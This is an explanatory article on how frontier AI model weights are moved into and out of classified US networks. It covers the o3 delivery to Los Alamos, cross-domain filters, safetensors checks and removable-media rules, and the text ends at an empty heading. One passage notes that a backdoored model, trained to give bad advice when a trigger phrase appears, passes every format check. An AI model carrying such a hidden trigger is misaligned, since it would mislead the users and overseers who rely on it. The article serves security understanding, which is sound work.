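# Controls on moving frontier AI model weights into and out of classified networks

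## How frontier models reach classified networks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Most people use them over the internet, sending requests to a data centre that the developer owns or rents, where the model runs and returns an answer. Governments cannot use them this way for secret material, which they keep on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. Instead, someone has to carry or send a copy of the model into the classified network, and do so again whenever the developer changes it.

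Before frontier models existed, governments developed controls for moving documents, maps and software patches between networks with different classification levels. Frontier models are difficult to handle under these controls because they are very large, they are valuable to thieves, and no inspector can read them line by line to see what they will do. Most of the public record on how governments manage this is American.

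### Weights, networks and the air gap

The files transferred to a classified network contain the model's weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model performs well. The developer can copy these files like any others. Anyone with a usable copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model without further help or permission from the developer. Other software is transferred with the weights, including safety filters (often smaller models, or "classifiers", that check requests and answers), but a thief could do without most of it.

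A classified network is a government network accredited to hold secret information, meaning that an official has reviewed its security and accepted the remaining risk. The US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has several networks at different levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified work and connects to the internet, SIPRNet handles classified information, and JWICS handles top-secret material, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, one level below Top Secret. The department rates cloud services on a parallel scale of "impact levels". Impact Level 6 covers storing and processing information up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Impact Level 7 is higher.

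SIPRNet and JWICS are both air-gapped, meaning they have no ordinary network connection to less trusted networks. Engineers call the less classified of any two networks the low side and the more classified one the high side, so SIPRNet is the high side relative to NIPRNet but the low side relative to JWICS. Air-gapped networks still need data from outside. In some places the data passes through cross-domain solutions, which are approved systems that pass selected data under enforced rules, and in others people carry it across on discs and drives. The transfer path includes every step, person, device and link between the developer and the classified network.

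A file moved onto a classified network could do harm once inside. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker cited by IBTimes UK, warned that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently on a classified one if nobody reviewed it properly before the transfer. Files transferred out of the network could also take secrets with them.

Commercial weights complicate this because a private company owns them. Information is classified when an official has judged that its disclosure would damage national security, and government rules then determine who may see it and how they must store it. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and the law protects it only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. When a developer's weights leave its data centre, they are ordinarily a trade secret and not classified.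 A courier who sold them to a competitor would therefore harm the company but would not necessarily disclose classified information.

Once the weights are on a machine that holds classified records, the government could train the model further on those records, a step known as tuning. The new weights may retain traces of the records, in which case a single file contains both the company's trade secret and government secrets. The government mainly wants controls that keep its records inside the classified network, while the developer wants controls that stop anyone, including the government, from keeping a spare copy of the model.

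### Who runs which models now

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company with tools in government agencies doing classified work, according to a BBC report reproduced by MyJoyOnline (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*), which dates the government's use of its models to 2024. In 2025, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed to develop military prototypes of their models, OpenAI under a two-year deal worth up to $200 million (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Early in 2026, the Pentagon sought to expand those agreements and put the models on its classified networks.

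The talks with Anthropic then broke down. The company would not drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows it to keep the company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

OpenAI signed its contract at the end of February, and its post *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in classified environments. OpenAI runs the safety filters, keeps its models off "edge devices" (computers in the field, possibly including those in weapons), and places its own security-cleared engineers alongside government users. An addition of March 2 excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they make a new agreement. This is OpenAI's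 own account of the contract, though the post quotes some clauses.

A broader set of deals came in May. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX (the owner of xAI, which makes the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 and allow "lawful operational use", a phrase that DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) quotes from the release. A company's signature does not mean that its models are running on classified networks. TechSpot pointed out that Reflection had not yet released any model when it signed, and several of the others signed at least partly to supply computing power. Some announcements about military AI concern unclassified systems, such as GenAI.mil, the platform on which much of the department's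 staff uses these models.

How much Claude is still used on classified networks is harder to establish than the official statements suggest. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that "about 90%" of the work had moved to other vendors. Michael added that all the work on Maven, the military's main data platform, had moved months before, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Later in the autumn, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, a spokesperson announced that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

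Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before that announcement, in intelligence work and in operations against Iran, and that Claude had been part of Maven. Their account conflicts with Michael's claim, unless the Iran work ran on some other system or parts of Maven moved later than he knew. The sources are anonymous and Michael is a party to the dispute, so neither account is fully reliable. Michael also made the most recent statement, on November 20, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes from CNBC. Asked about current use of Claude, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities". The department has probably stopped using Claude for its main classified workloads, but his answer doesn't rule out some residual use elsewhere in the department.

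### Clouds, contractors and government machines

Weights on a classified network can be stored in three kinds of place, and the place determines whose staff can access them.

One route is a classified region of a commercial cloud. A cloud provider sets aside data centres for secret work and connects them to the government's network instead of the internet. The developer delivers its weights into that region, and users on the classified network send their requests there. TechSpot notes that this lets the Pentagon use secure cloud systems it already has, without building new infrastructure. OpenAI's February agreement uses this route. It leaves the developer with a good deal of control, since its own staff can run the filters and watch for misuse, but the developer does not control the physical security of the facility that holds the weights.

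Models also reach classified networks through contractors' platforms, where a software company sells the government a system for some job and the model is one component. Palantir operates the Maven Smart System, which organises intelligence and other data, and Claude reached classified users largely through it. The contractor's engineers fit the model into the product and test the product around it. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed that such models are "not just plug and play". The platform may itself run in a cloud provider's classified region, so a single delivery can involve staff from the developer, the contractor, the cloud company and the agency.

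Finally, the weights can go onto hardware at a government site. The developer gives up the most control in this arrangement, because the site's staff run the machine and the company may have nobody on site after installation. In return, the government does not have to depend on an outside data centre.

Some suppliers have less to lose from theft of their weights on any of these routes. NVIDIA's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, so stealing them in transit would be pointless. An attacker could still have reason to alter them, so checking what arrives matters as much as it does for a closed model.

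### The delivery to Los Alamos

The best public account of a physical delivery comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Early in 2025, OpenAI set out a plan in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* to work with Microsoft to install one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Researchers from Los Alamos and its two sister laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the machine. Los Alamos announced that Venado would move to a secure, classified network.

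OpenAI delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory the following January, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The laboratory's computers have no link to the wider internet. Scientists began using o3 for a wide range of research, and in August the Venado supercomputer moved onto a secure network so that they could use the model for weapons work.

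Keating's report is the only source for the briefcases. In its announcement that August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, but did not say how the weights got there. Still, Keating toured the computing centre with its director and talked with the people who run the machine, and nothing in the announcement contradicts him.

By Keating's dates, the weights reached Venado about three months before the machine joined the secure network. If that is right, the briefcases went to an isolated but not yet classified computer, and Los Alamos later moved the whole computer to the classified network, presumably with the model on it. The laboratory says only that the move happened "earlier this year", so the order may have been different, and neither account mentions whether anyone loaded the weights again afterward. Most deliveries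 will not involve moving an entire supercomputer. Moving Venado cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using it, which is a large part of why Los Alamos planned two new machines, one for weapons research and one for less classified science.

Armed guards can help stop someone from taking the case by force in transit, but they offer little protection against a person whose job is to open it. A single delivery can also involve many organisations. In this one, OpenAI owned the weights, Triad National Security manages the laboratory, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency oversees it, and scientists from three sites use the installed model. Putting a newer model on Venado requires another transfer.

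### Crossings over a model's life

The first load gets the briefcases and the publicity, but it is only the beginning of the traffic.

New versions of a model also have to be transferred. Michael remarked that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week", and gave this as his main reason for wanting several suppliers. Each added supplier means another series of weights to transfer. The government versions may also differ from the public ones. Anthropic made one called ClaudeGov. A Pentagon contract document that Biddle obtained calls for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates"; OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A specially tuned model has its own set of weights, so nobody can verify it by checking that it matches the public release. Who may decide on such updates is also in dispute. The federal appeals court that upheld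 Anthropic's designation treated the company's theoretical ability to push updates as a point against it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Developers can update safety filters separately from the main model. OpenAI's February contract has the company "running and updating classifiers" on the deployed system, which implies recurring transfers across the network boundary even if the main model never changes. These files are likely to be far smaller than the weights, but a new filter can widen or narrow what users get from the system without any change to the weights. File size is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a filter should be reviewed.

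Logs and tuned copies of a model may also need to come out of a classified network. Logs record what users asked and what the model answered. They help a developer find faults and see whether the customer is respecting the agreed limits, but they will often be classified themselves. OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Cleared staff could do that by reading logs on the classified network, or someone could bring selected logs out to the company; OpenAI does not specify which. Tuned copies are even harder to bring out, because the improvements a developer might want to learn from may consist partly of classified information.

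When a model is retired, complete copies may remain on the drive that carried the weights in, on backups and on disks that technicians pull from servers. The department's statement about Anthropic refers to ceasing "use", but unless these copies are erased, the department may still hold a working copy of Claude after it stops using the model.

### How large the file is

The size of a set of weights is roughly the number of parameters, as engineers call the individual numbers, multiplied by the storage each one takes. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each:

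1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB)

A single-layer DVD holds 4.7 gigabytes, so the model would fill about 213 of them. It would also fit on one small solid-state drive. Over a network link the same file is eight trillion bits, which takes 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours, at one gigabit per second (Gb/s), and 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, at ten. Developers often store weights more or less precisely than one byte each, and everything scales in proportion:

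| Storage per parameter | File size | Single-layer DVDs | Time at 1 Gb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a byte | 0.5 TB | 107 | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| One byte | 1 TB | 213 | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Two bytes | 2 TB | 426 | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

One trillion parameters is a realistic size for a frontier model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that releases its weights openly, published that count for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. Closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their models' parameter counts, so any figure for GPT or Claude is a guess.

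The times in the table are minimums, because they assume a full-speed link with no other traffic and leave out the copying at either end and every check in between. They still suggest that bandwidth will seldom delay an update, and that a delivery lasting days or weeks spends most of that time waiting for people and inspections. The choice of medium makes a larger practical difference. Somebody has to write, label, count and read each of 213 discs without a fault, whereas a drive is only one object to track or lose. OpenAI has never published a parameter count for o3, but a trillion-parameter model would have taken up only a small part of one of those briefcases.

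## Cross-domain solutions and what they can check in a weight file

Whether a terabyte of weights arrives on a drive or over a cable, someone has to approve its entry into the classified network. That decision relies largely on automated checks designed for documents. Weights pass some of these checks more easily than a Word file does, while others give the operator almost no information about a model.

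### What the term covers

The Committee on National Security Systems defines a cross-domain solution as "a form of controlled interface" for accessing or transferring information between security domains, by hand or automatically, according to Nextgov's *Bridging the gap*. The definition comes from the committee's Instruction 4009, a glossary that US agencies share, and the Department of Defense adopts it in *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (Instruction 8540.01, 2015). A security domain operates at a single level, under one security policy and one administering authority. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a Pentagon briefing, gives as examples NIPRNet, SIPRNet, JWICS, the Secret networks that the US shares with partners, and the data bus inside a vehicle. The level includes rules about who may receive the information, so two networks that both carry Secret material can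 be separate domains.

There are three kinds of cross-domain solution. An access solution lets someone use a system in another domain without moving any files. The user's keystrokes and mouse movements go down to the less classified system, and a picture of its screen comes back up. Adam reports that agencies have deployed more of these than of any other kind. In principle, an analyst at a SIPRNet terminal could use one to work with a commercial model on the less classified system without anyone moving the weights. But a classified question would leave the classified network as the analyst typed it, so secret work requires moving the model onto the classified network.

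A transfer solution moves data between domains, in one direction or both, and filters it on the way. Model weights would go through this kind of solution. A multilevel solution is a database or file store that holds data labelled at several levels and controls access by label. Agencies usually attach a transfer solution to it to change the label when information moves between levels.

### Firewalls, diodes and hand-carried discs

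Adam's briefing compares cross-domain solutions with firewalls, which people sometimes mistake them for. A firewall normally joins networks at the same security level and blocks some of the traffic between them, while a cross-domain solution joins networks at different levels and allows only flows that an official has approved. Most firewalls forward network packets, but a cross-domain solution takes the data out of the packets, inspects the content and sends on only what passes. It also supports far fewer services, typically email, messages and file transfer, and it needs special government testing, whereas commercial testing is enough for a firewall.

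A data diode is hardware that physically cannot carry data backward, often a fibre-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists diodes and content-filtering software as separate components of a cross-domain solution. A diode does not inspect the data, so a malicious file passes in the permitted direction as easily as a harmless one. However, code that gets inside cannot use the same link to send data back, and a link that brings weights in cannot also carry them out.

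One-way flow makes large transfers harder because ordinary file transfer depends on the receiver confirming what has arrived. In *Air-Gapped Network*, a master's thesis on exchanging files with isolated systems, Dave had to build a separate acknowledgement mechanism because the diode blocked the normal one. Anyone sending a terabyte through a diode needs a similar mechanism or has to send enough duplicate data for the receiver to fill the gaps.

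Sources differ on whether a disc carried by hand counts as a cross-domain solution. *Birds of a Feather* (Bachicha, 2022), a talk by the engineer who led this work at Sandia National Laboratories, includes "sneakernet" (walking a disc or drive from one machine to another) alongside diodes as a way of operating one. The Department of Defense covers removable media in the same policy but under separate rules, and Adam lists fewer leaks and infections from removable media among the reasons to install a cross-domain solution. It makes more sense here to treat hand-carried media separately, because a disc enforces no rules itself and any protection comes from the people and scanning stations at either end.

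### One document's passage

Few operators describe their filters in public. *Cross-domain Transfer* (Gwin and Barrett, 2016), a two-part article, describes one exception, the Information Support Server Environment (ISSE), a transfer system from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The article is ten years old, so its figures are historical, but it gives a good picture of what happens to a file during a transfer.

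Suppose an analyst wants to send a briefing document from NIPRNet up to SIPRNet. She submits it to a server on the low side, by email or by placing it in a designated folder. The system checks that she is an authorised user and that this route accepts the type of data she is sending, both of which Dave's design also required. Next, a filter checks that the file's contents match its stated type. ISSE accepted more than 140 types, including Office files, images, video and databases. Further filters scan for viruses, check for a digital signature and search the text for listed words. If any filter flags the document, the system moves it from the queue to a reviewer's inbox, according to the half of the article published by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre on cybersecurity.

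A document that passes inspection may still be converted. Office files and PDFs are so complicated that a program that inspects them thoroughly is complicated too, and Everfox, which sells cross-domain products, warns that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the checker itself. The alternative is content disarm and reconstruction, in which software extracts the text and pictures, discards the original file along with anything hidden in its structure, and builds a clean file from what it extracted.

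The file then crosses the boundary. In ISSE, a device called a guard handles each direction as a separate "thread" with its own rules, so an operator can set looser rules for incoming files than for outgoing ones. Many designs put a diode at this point. A server on the high side then delivers the file to its recipient. The operator can also require a person to approve the release first, which is more common for outgoing files. An audit tool can record who sent what throughout the process and alert the administrator to anything unusual.

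The Department of Defense defines this filtering as inspecting data in transit to see whether it meets "pre-defined policy", so the system can enforce only rules that someone has written in advance. People can write useful rules for documents, such as a ban on macros or on the words "Top Secret".

### Raise the Bar and the British patterns

The US Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution Assessment and Authorization Policy* (2024) describes past cross-domain solutions as deficient in development, deployment and use. The National Security Agency (NSA) responded to these deficiencies with a stricter set of requirements called Raise the Bar, which it first published in 2018, according to Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar*. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 requires agencies to report their progress toward meeting them. The requirements apply to every cross-domain solution that protects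 US classified information or is for sale abroad, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*.

A product must pass a laboratory assessment and join an approved "baseline list" before an agency can deploy it. Testers then test it at the site where it will run, and officials renew the approval each year. The NSA updates the requirements annually as it learns of new threats. Adam advises agencies to buy a listed product if they can, since building a new one takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars.

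The NSA keeps the detailed requirements on restricted government sites, so outsiders must infer the design rules from what vendors publish. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* lists "redundant", "always-invoked" and "non-bypassable" among the desired properties. Roughly, this means that a single faulty filter should not open the boundary, and no file should skip a filter or go around it. It isn't public whether the NSA has set any filtering requirements for model weights.

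British guidance has been more open about the reasoning. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published 13 principles, each a protection against one type of attack, as UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* reported. It also published one design pattern for importing data and another for exporting it. The import pattern follows a rule of "transform and verify", which Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* explains from a vendor's perspective. Software on the low side converts a complex file into a simple format, and a hardware device verifies the result before it goes through. Because the format is simple, the verifier can be small, so engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than a full PDF reader.

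By British standards, a diode alone is also not enough. In the 13 principles on the same page, the NCSC treated attacks through the network protocol and attacks through the content as separate concerns. A one-way link that strips and rebuilds packet headers deals with protocol attacks, but stopping a malicious spreadsheet inside the packets requires the transformation step.

The risk in exporting is different, because the file may contain secrets. The British consultancy Logiq cautions against treating import and export as a single gateway used in both directions. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) recommends separate import and export flows, each with its own one-way hardware.

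In May 2026 the NCSC issued new guidance that moves away from this scheme. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) says that cross domain is "not just a single appliance" between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC now describes a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves, and that the original import and export patterns are being phased out. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) lists six new principles and says the replacement patterns were still to come. A British team planning to import a frontier model that spring would have had to work from the new principles without a current template.

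### Pickle and safetensors

How much a filter can establish about weights depends first on the file format. Saving a model turns objects in memory into a stream of bytes, and loading it turns the bytes back into objects, a step programmers call deserialisation. Security Boulevard's *Preventing injection flaws and insecure deserialisation* (2026) explains that software that rebuilds complex objects from untrusted data can trigger functions its developers never meant to run.

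Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, has this weakness. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading the file can run code chosen by whoever made it. PyTorch, a software library for building many of today's models, used pickle for saved weights for years. Recent versions refuse most such calls by default, which reduces the danger for anyone using an up-to-date copy with the default setting. A filter at the boundary would still have to go through the instructions and judge which were harmless, which is more like reviewing a program than checking data.

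Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, created safetensors to remove the problem. A safetensors file starts with a number giving the length of its header, followed by the header and then the weights. The header is plain text that lists the name, number type and shape of each tensor (a grid of numbers, of which a large model has hundreds or thousands) and the positions where its data begins and ends. The format contains no instructions for the loader to run.

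A filter can test such a file with simple arithmetic. If the header declares a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers at two bytes each, the data must occupy:

8,192 × 8,192 × 2 = 134,217,728 bytes

If the stated positions enclose any other number of bytes, the file is faulty. The format also forbids gaps and overlaps between tensors, so every byte after the header must belong to a tensor that the header declares. A filter can also compare the tensors' names and shapes with a list from the developer. Few office documents can be checked this completely. The conversion step in the old British import pattern is supposed to produce a simple format, and safetensors is already close to that.

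This doesn't make the whole delivery safe. The program that reads the file could have a flaw, and the header has an optional free-text field that an operator would want to read or strip. If a closed developer uses a private format, it has to convert the weights first, or someone has to write and test a new filter. The weights also need executable software to run them, so a rule against executable content would stop the delivery.

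### What the numbers do not reveal

Besides checking the format and sizes, a filter can compute the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with one the developer sent separately. It can also verify a signature, which ties the file to a key the developer holds. Both are strong checks that the file is the one the developer approved, and they work even on terabyte-sized files. However, they can't detect tampering that happened before the developer signed the file.

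The filters that look inside documents lose much of their value here. Word searches show the problem best, because in a file this large, short words turn up by accident. If the bytes were random, the expected number of chance matches for one particular four-letter word in a terabyte would be:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 256⁴ ≈ 233

A five-letter word would appear about once by chance, and a six-letter word hardly ever. Real weights are not perfectly random, so the true counts would differ, but searching a model for a list of short code words would probably send every delivery to a reviewer needlessly. The sensible response is to turn the word search off for weights or confine it to the header. A virus scanner gets fewer chance matches because it looks for longer patterns, but it only finds kinds of malicious code that someone has already described.

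These checks don't show how the model will behave. Any number of the right type is a valid weight, so there is no list of forbidden values to compare the file with. A model trained to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears would have the same tensor names, shapes and sizes as one without that training. People have to run and test a model to learn how it behaves, and no boundary filter does that. The same limitation applies to outgoing files, because any traces of secret records in a tuned model won't appear as words that a filter could find.

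### Slicing and rebuilding a model

Most transfer systems were built for files far smaller than a model. ISSE accepted files under 2 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model would have needed to be split into more than 500 pieces. For files too large to send whole, the laboratory had the Large File Slicer, which it first fielded in January 2015 for very high-resolution photographs. According to CSIAC, the tool cut a file into small packages, sent them through the guard in parallel with security and malware checks, and reassembled the original on the other side.

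Cutting a weight file at arbitrary points separates most of the data from the header that describes it. A filter inspecting a middle piece has no description of the bytes and cannot check the hash of the whole file, so those checks have to wait until the file is reassembled, before anyone loads the model. Developers can avoid this problem because they already divide large models into several files, each with its own header, plus an index of which file holds each tensor. If the developer keeps each file below the system's size limit, every file that crosses is complete and the filter can check it fully.

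Inspection also takes time. A filter that reads 100 megabytes a second, for example, would need about 2.8 hours for a single pass over a terabyte, and each filter in a series could need its own pass. This delay is tolerable for a monthly update, but it is another reason to choose checks that give the operator useful information.

Rebuilding a model could mean two things. The milder is to copy the numbers in each tensor from the delivered file into a new one. This discards anything odd in the container and leaves the model unchanged, but it may change the file's hash. The developer's signature would then no longer match, and the site would need either a fingerprint of the numbers themselves or a new signature from someone it trusts.

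The drastic version would alter the weights, much as an image filter slightly degrades a picture to destroy anything hidden in its pixels. Models often still work well after such changes, and developers routinely round weights to make models smaller, with modest losses in performance. But any alteration produces a slightly different model from the one the developer tested, so the test results no longer strictly apply, and rounding might not remove a harmful behaviour introduced in training. The mild version therefore seems preferable, even though it leaves the weights, the most worrying part of the file, unchanged.

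Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems* advertises hardware checks that are both "syntactic and semantic", meaning they cover how the data is arranged and whether its values make sense. With weights, the hardware could check the arrangement almost completely, but its check of the values could do little more than reject impossible ones, such as an infinity.

### The route into Citadel

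The clearest recent example of software moving this way is at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the US military's shared computing. In June 2025, DISA received approval to use a cross-domain solution from Amazon Web Services inside Citadel, its software development environment. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a link between an unclassified "software factory" at Impact Level 5, which is for more sensitive unclassified work, and a classified one at Impact Level 6. The customers are DISA's DevSecOps users, teams that write, secure and operate software as one continuous process.

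Before this, moving data between the two levels often meant burning CDs by hand. Mohseni presents the new route as a faster alternative but does not claim that disc burning has ended. He gives no size limit, list of accepted file types or details of the filters.

He also never mentions AI models, and there is no public evidence of weights being moved by this route. It would be an obvious candidate in some ways, since the department's May 2026 agreements with AI companies, including Amazon, cover Impact Level 6. But the Citadel route starts in DISA's own unclassified factory, so weights would first have to be moved there from the developer's data centre. The system would also have to accept files hundreds of times larger than an ordinary software package.

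Adam notes that DISA also operates shared cross-domain services, as do cloud providers under government contract, though he doesn't name the providers. Department of Defense policy favours shared services over separate installations. A new customer can join a shared service without further approval if the service's authorisation already covers the job, including its classification levels, data types, filters and flows. If the authorisation didn't cover the format of the weights, it would have to be changed, and a department-wide security group would have to review the change. For urgent missions, the department allows an interim approval within 24 to 48 hours.

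Vendors promote their products for AI, but mostly for uses in which the model stays where it is. The Nextgov article, by two Everfox employees, describes a hypothetical analyst who sends public news and imagery to a model already on the classified network. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox MESA Added to NCDSMO Baseline List* reports on a product that could let users in one environment reach a model developed in another.

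### Who controls the filters

With an automated route, nobody has to copy valuable files to a portable device and carry it away, which is the part of the process that most resembles theft. Dave describes manual transfer as slow, error-prone and open to abuse by insiders. A working cross-domain service applies the same filters to every file and records each transfer without relying on anyone to fill in a form.

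It also shifts a good deal of trust to the people who run the service. An administrator decides which accounts may send files, which formats the system accepts and what each filter rejects. Adam calls cross-domain solutions high-value targets and lists malicious administrators, malicious users and attacks through suppliers among the threats. Suppliers matter because a cross-domain solution needs regular patches, all of which come from the vendor.

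Sharing systems between organisations concentrates that trust further. ISSE once ran at 160 locations, and by September 2015 only 73 systems remained, but Gwin and Barrett reported that these carried far more data than the earlier, larger set had. One organisation cut 18 systems at seven sites to three systems at three sites, and its traffic rose to more than a billion files a year. Shared systems were cheaper, and their hosts could afford full-time administrators. One failure would affect every organisation connected to the system, but Gwin and Barrett considered this a minor concern.

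If several competing developers sent their weights through one cloud provider's service, a corrupt administrator there might be able to interfere with all of them, whereas a courier carries one company's drive at a time. How much the administrator could do would depend on the design. If the weights stay encrypted until they reach the machine that runs them, the administrator can't use them without the key, but the filters can't inspect them either. An operator has to choose where to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that point can obtain a usable copy.

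Some safeguards limit what one administrator can do unnoticed. The rules themselves can be tested, and changes to the product go back to an approved laboratory. The Department of Defense requires immediate notification up the chain of command if a system is found running outside its approved configuration. When data crosses more than one boundary, such as from unclassified to Secret and then to Top Secret, the department suggests using a different product at each, so that one flaw doesn't compromise both.

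ISSE's audit tool sent its records and alerts to the administrator, which helps catch a careless user but is little help if the administrator is misbehaving. Someone outside the team that runs the filters therefore has to receive the same records and know enough about model deliveries to notice one that should not have happened.

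## Removable-media rules on classified networks

If no cross-domain service will accept a file as large as a model, someone has to carry the weights in on a disc or drive. The US Committee on National Security Systems' *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010) advises agencies to use network shares, web portals or cross-domain solutions where they can, and to reserve removable media for work that can't succeed without them. Agencies may also ban removable media entirely.

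The best-known US rule on removable media deals with data leaving a classified network.

### The order against writing

US Cyber Command, which defends the military's networks, issued Communications Tasking Order (CTO) 10-133 on November 27, 2010, after a soldier copied classified files from SIPRNet. The order required all Defense Department organisations to "immediately disable the write capability on all SIPRNet machines as a default setting", according to the U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010). Write capability is the ability to copy data from the computer onto a disc or drive.

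The order defines removable media to include CDs, DVDs, memory cards, tape, flash drives and removable hard drives. It excludes backup tapes and disks, and hard drives that staff remove under a secure facility's own rules, unless someone intends to distribute them.

The Air Force went further, ordering airmen on December 3 to stop using removable media on SIPRNet, even on stand-alone machines, or risk a court martial (UPI, 2010). A department memo from that November, quoted by eWeek, called the write block a "temporary technical solution".

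Sixteen years later the block is still in force. STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026) reproduces the relevant check from the June 2026 edition of a Pentagon security checklist, which tests for compliance with the order's successor, CTO 10-133A. The 2013 edition, also on STIG Viewer (2013), began with the same test under the original order. The 2026 check has five parts:

1. Writing to removable media is off by default on every machine connected to SIPRNet.
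2. Any exception to that setting has specific approval and goes through the department's device-control software.
3. The authorising official, who accepts the security risk of running the system, has approved each person who may transfer data from it.
4. The system's security manager keeps a list of those people.
5. The site has written procedures for removable media, approved by the authorising official.

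The checklist rates a failure as medium severity. It exempts only urgent, short-term operations in places that don't yet have fixed facilities.

### How sites block writing and grant exceptions

Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, described the technical controls to a Senate committee. Takai was the department's chief information officer and Ferguson a senior intelligence official. The preferred tool was the Host Based Security System, software installed on each workstation and monitored centrally. One of its modules blocked removable media. The software reported each write as it happened on the few machines where writing was allowed, and it also reported unauthorised attempts. Where the system was not yet installed, sites removed the CD-writing software, took out the disc drives or blocked external devices in the computer's settings.

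The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks*, a voluntary guide for companies with SIPRNet terminals, has the contractor test each computer to confirm that it can no longer write to removable media. The contractor then records how it disabled writing and tested the block on each computer, and sets up an audit to keep the block in place.

Exceptions go to named people for stated reasons. The Army agency required each request to name the people and systems involved and show a validated mission need, and only its executive director could approve it. A contractor needs a letter from its government customer accepting the risk, and a new one for each additional employee who needs to write to removable media. It also has to log every document that leaves SIPRNet. The log records the document's subject, type and size, when it was transferred, who asked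 for it, who copied it and on which computer. The rules on who may hold this permission are part of the separate data transfer officer system.

CTO 10-133 covers only SIPRNet. A month later, the Committee on National Security Systems' *Reducing the Risk of Removable Media in National Security Systems* (2010) recommended similar measures for national security systems generally, which include other classified networks such as JWICS. These measures include written authorisation for each user and each machine, and a weekly review of the record of writes to look for abnormally large transfers. The weekly review suits model weights well, because a terabyte-sized copy would stand out among ordinary documents.

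### Reading data onto the network

Loading a delivered model does not require permission to write to removable media. The classified machine reads the drive and copies the weights to its own storage, which the write block does not affect. The title of the 2026 check refers to "System to Media Transfer", meaning the transfer of data from the network onto a disc or drive. The developer writes the delivery drive on its own computers, where the order does not apply.

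The committee's advisory would prohibit all use of removable media on workstations, including reading from it, unless an appropriate authority has allowed it. The contractor checklist also requires flash drives to be scanned with an NSA file-cleaning tool for transfers in both directions.

Most of the protection for incoming media comes from the committee's national policy, which it wrote after malicious software got onto government networks. The committee argues in the foreword that the main problem is that ordinary network settings fail to stop malicious code from running, and that the media are secondary. The policy calls for staff to check a drive on a stand-alone computer before anyone inserts it into a classified system. They should confirm that the drive holds only the files the job needs, that those files are authentic and that a scan finds nothing malicious. The classified system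 should also not run anything automatically when someone plugs the drive in. If the drive is encrypted, staff have to decrypt it on the stand-alone computer before they can check it, as with a cross-domain filter.

### Rules for the disc or drive

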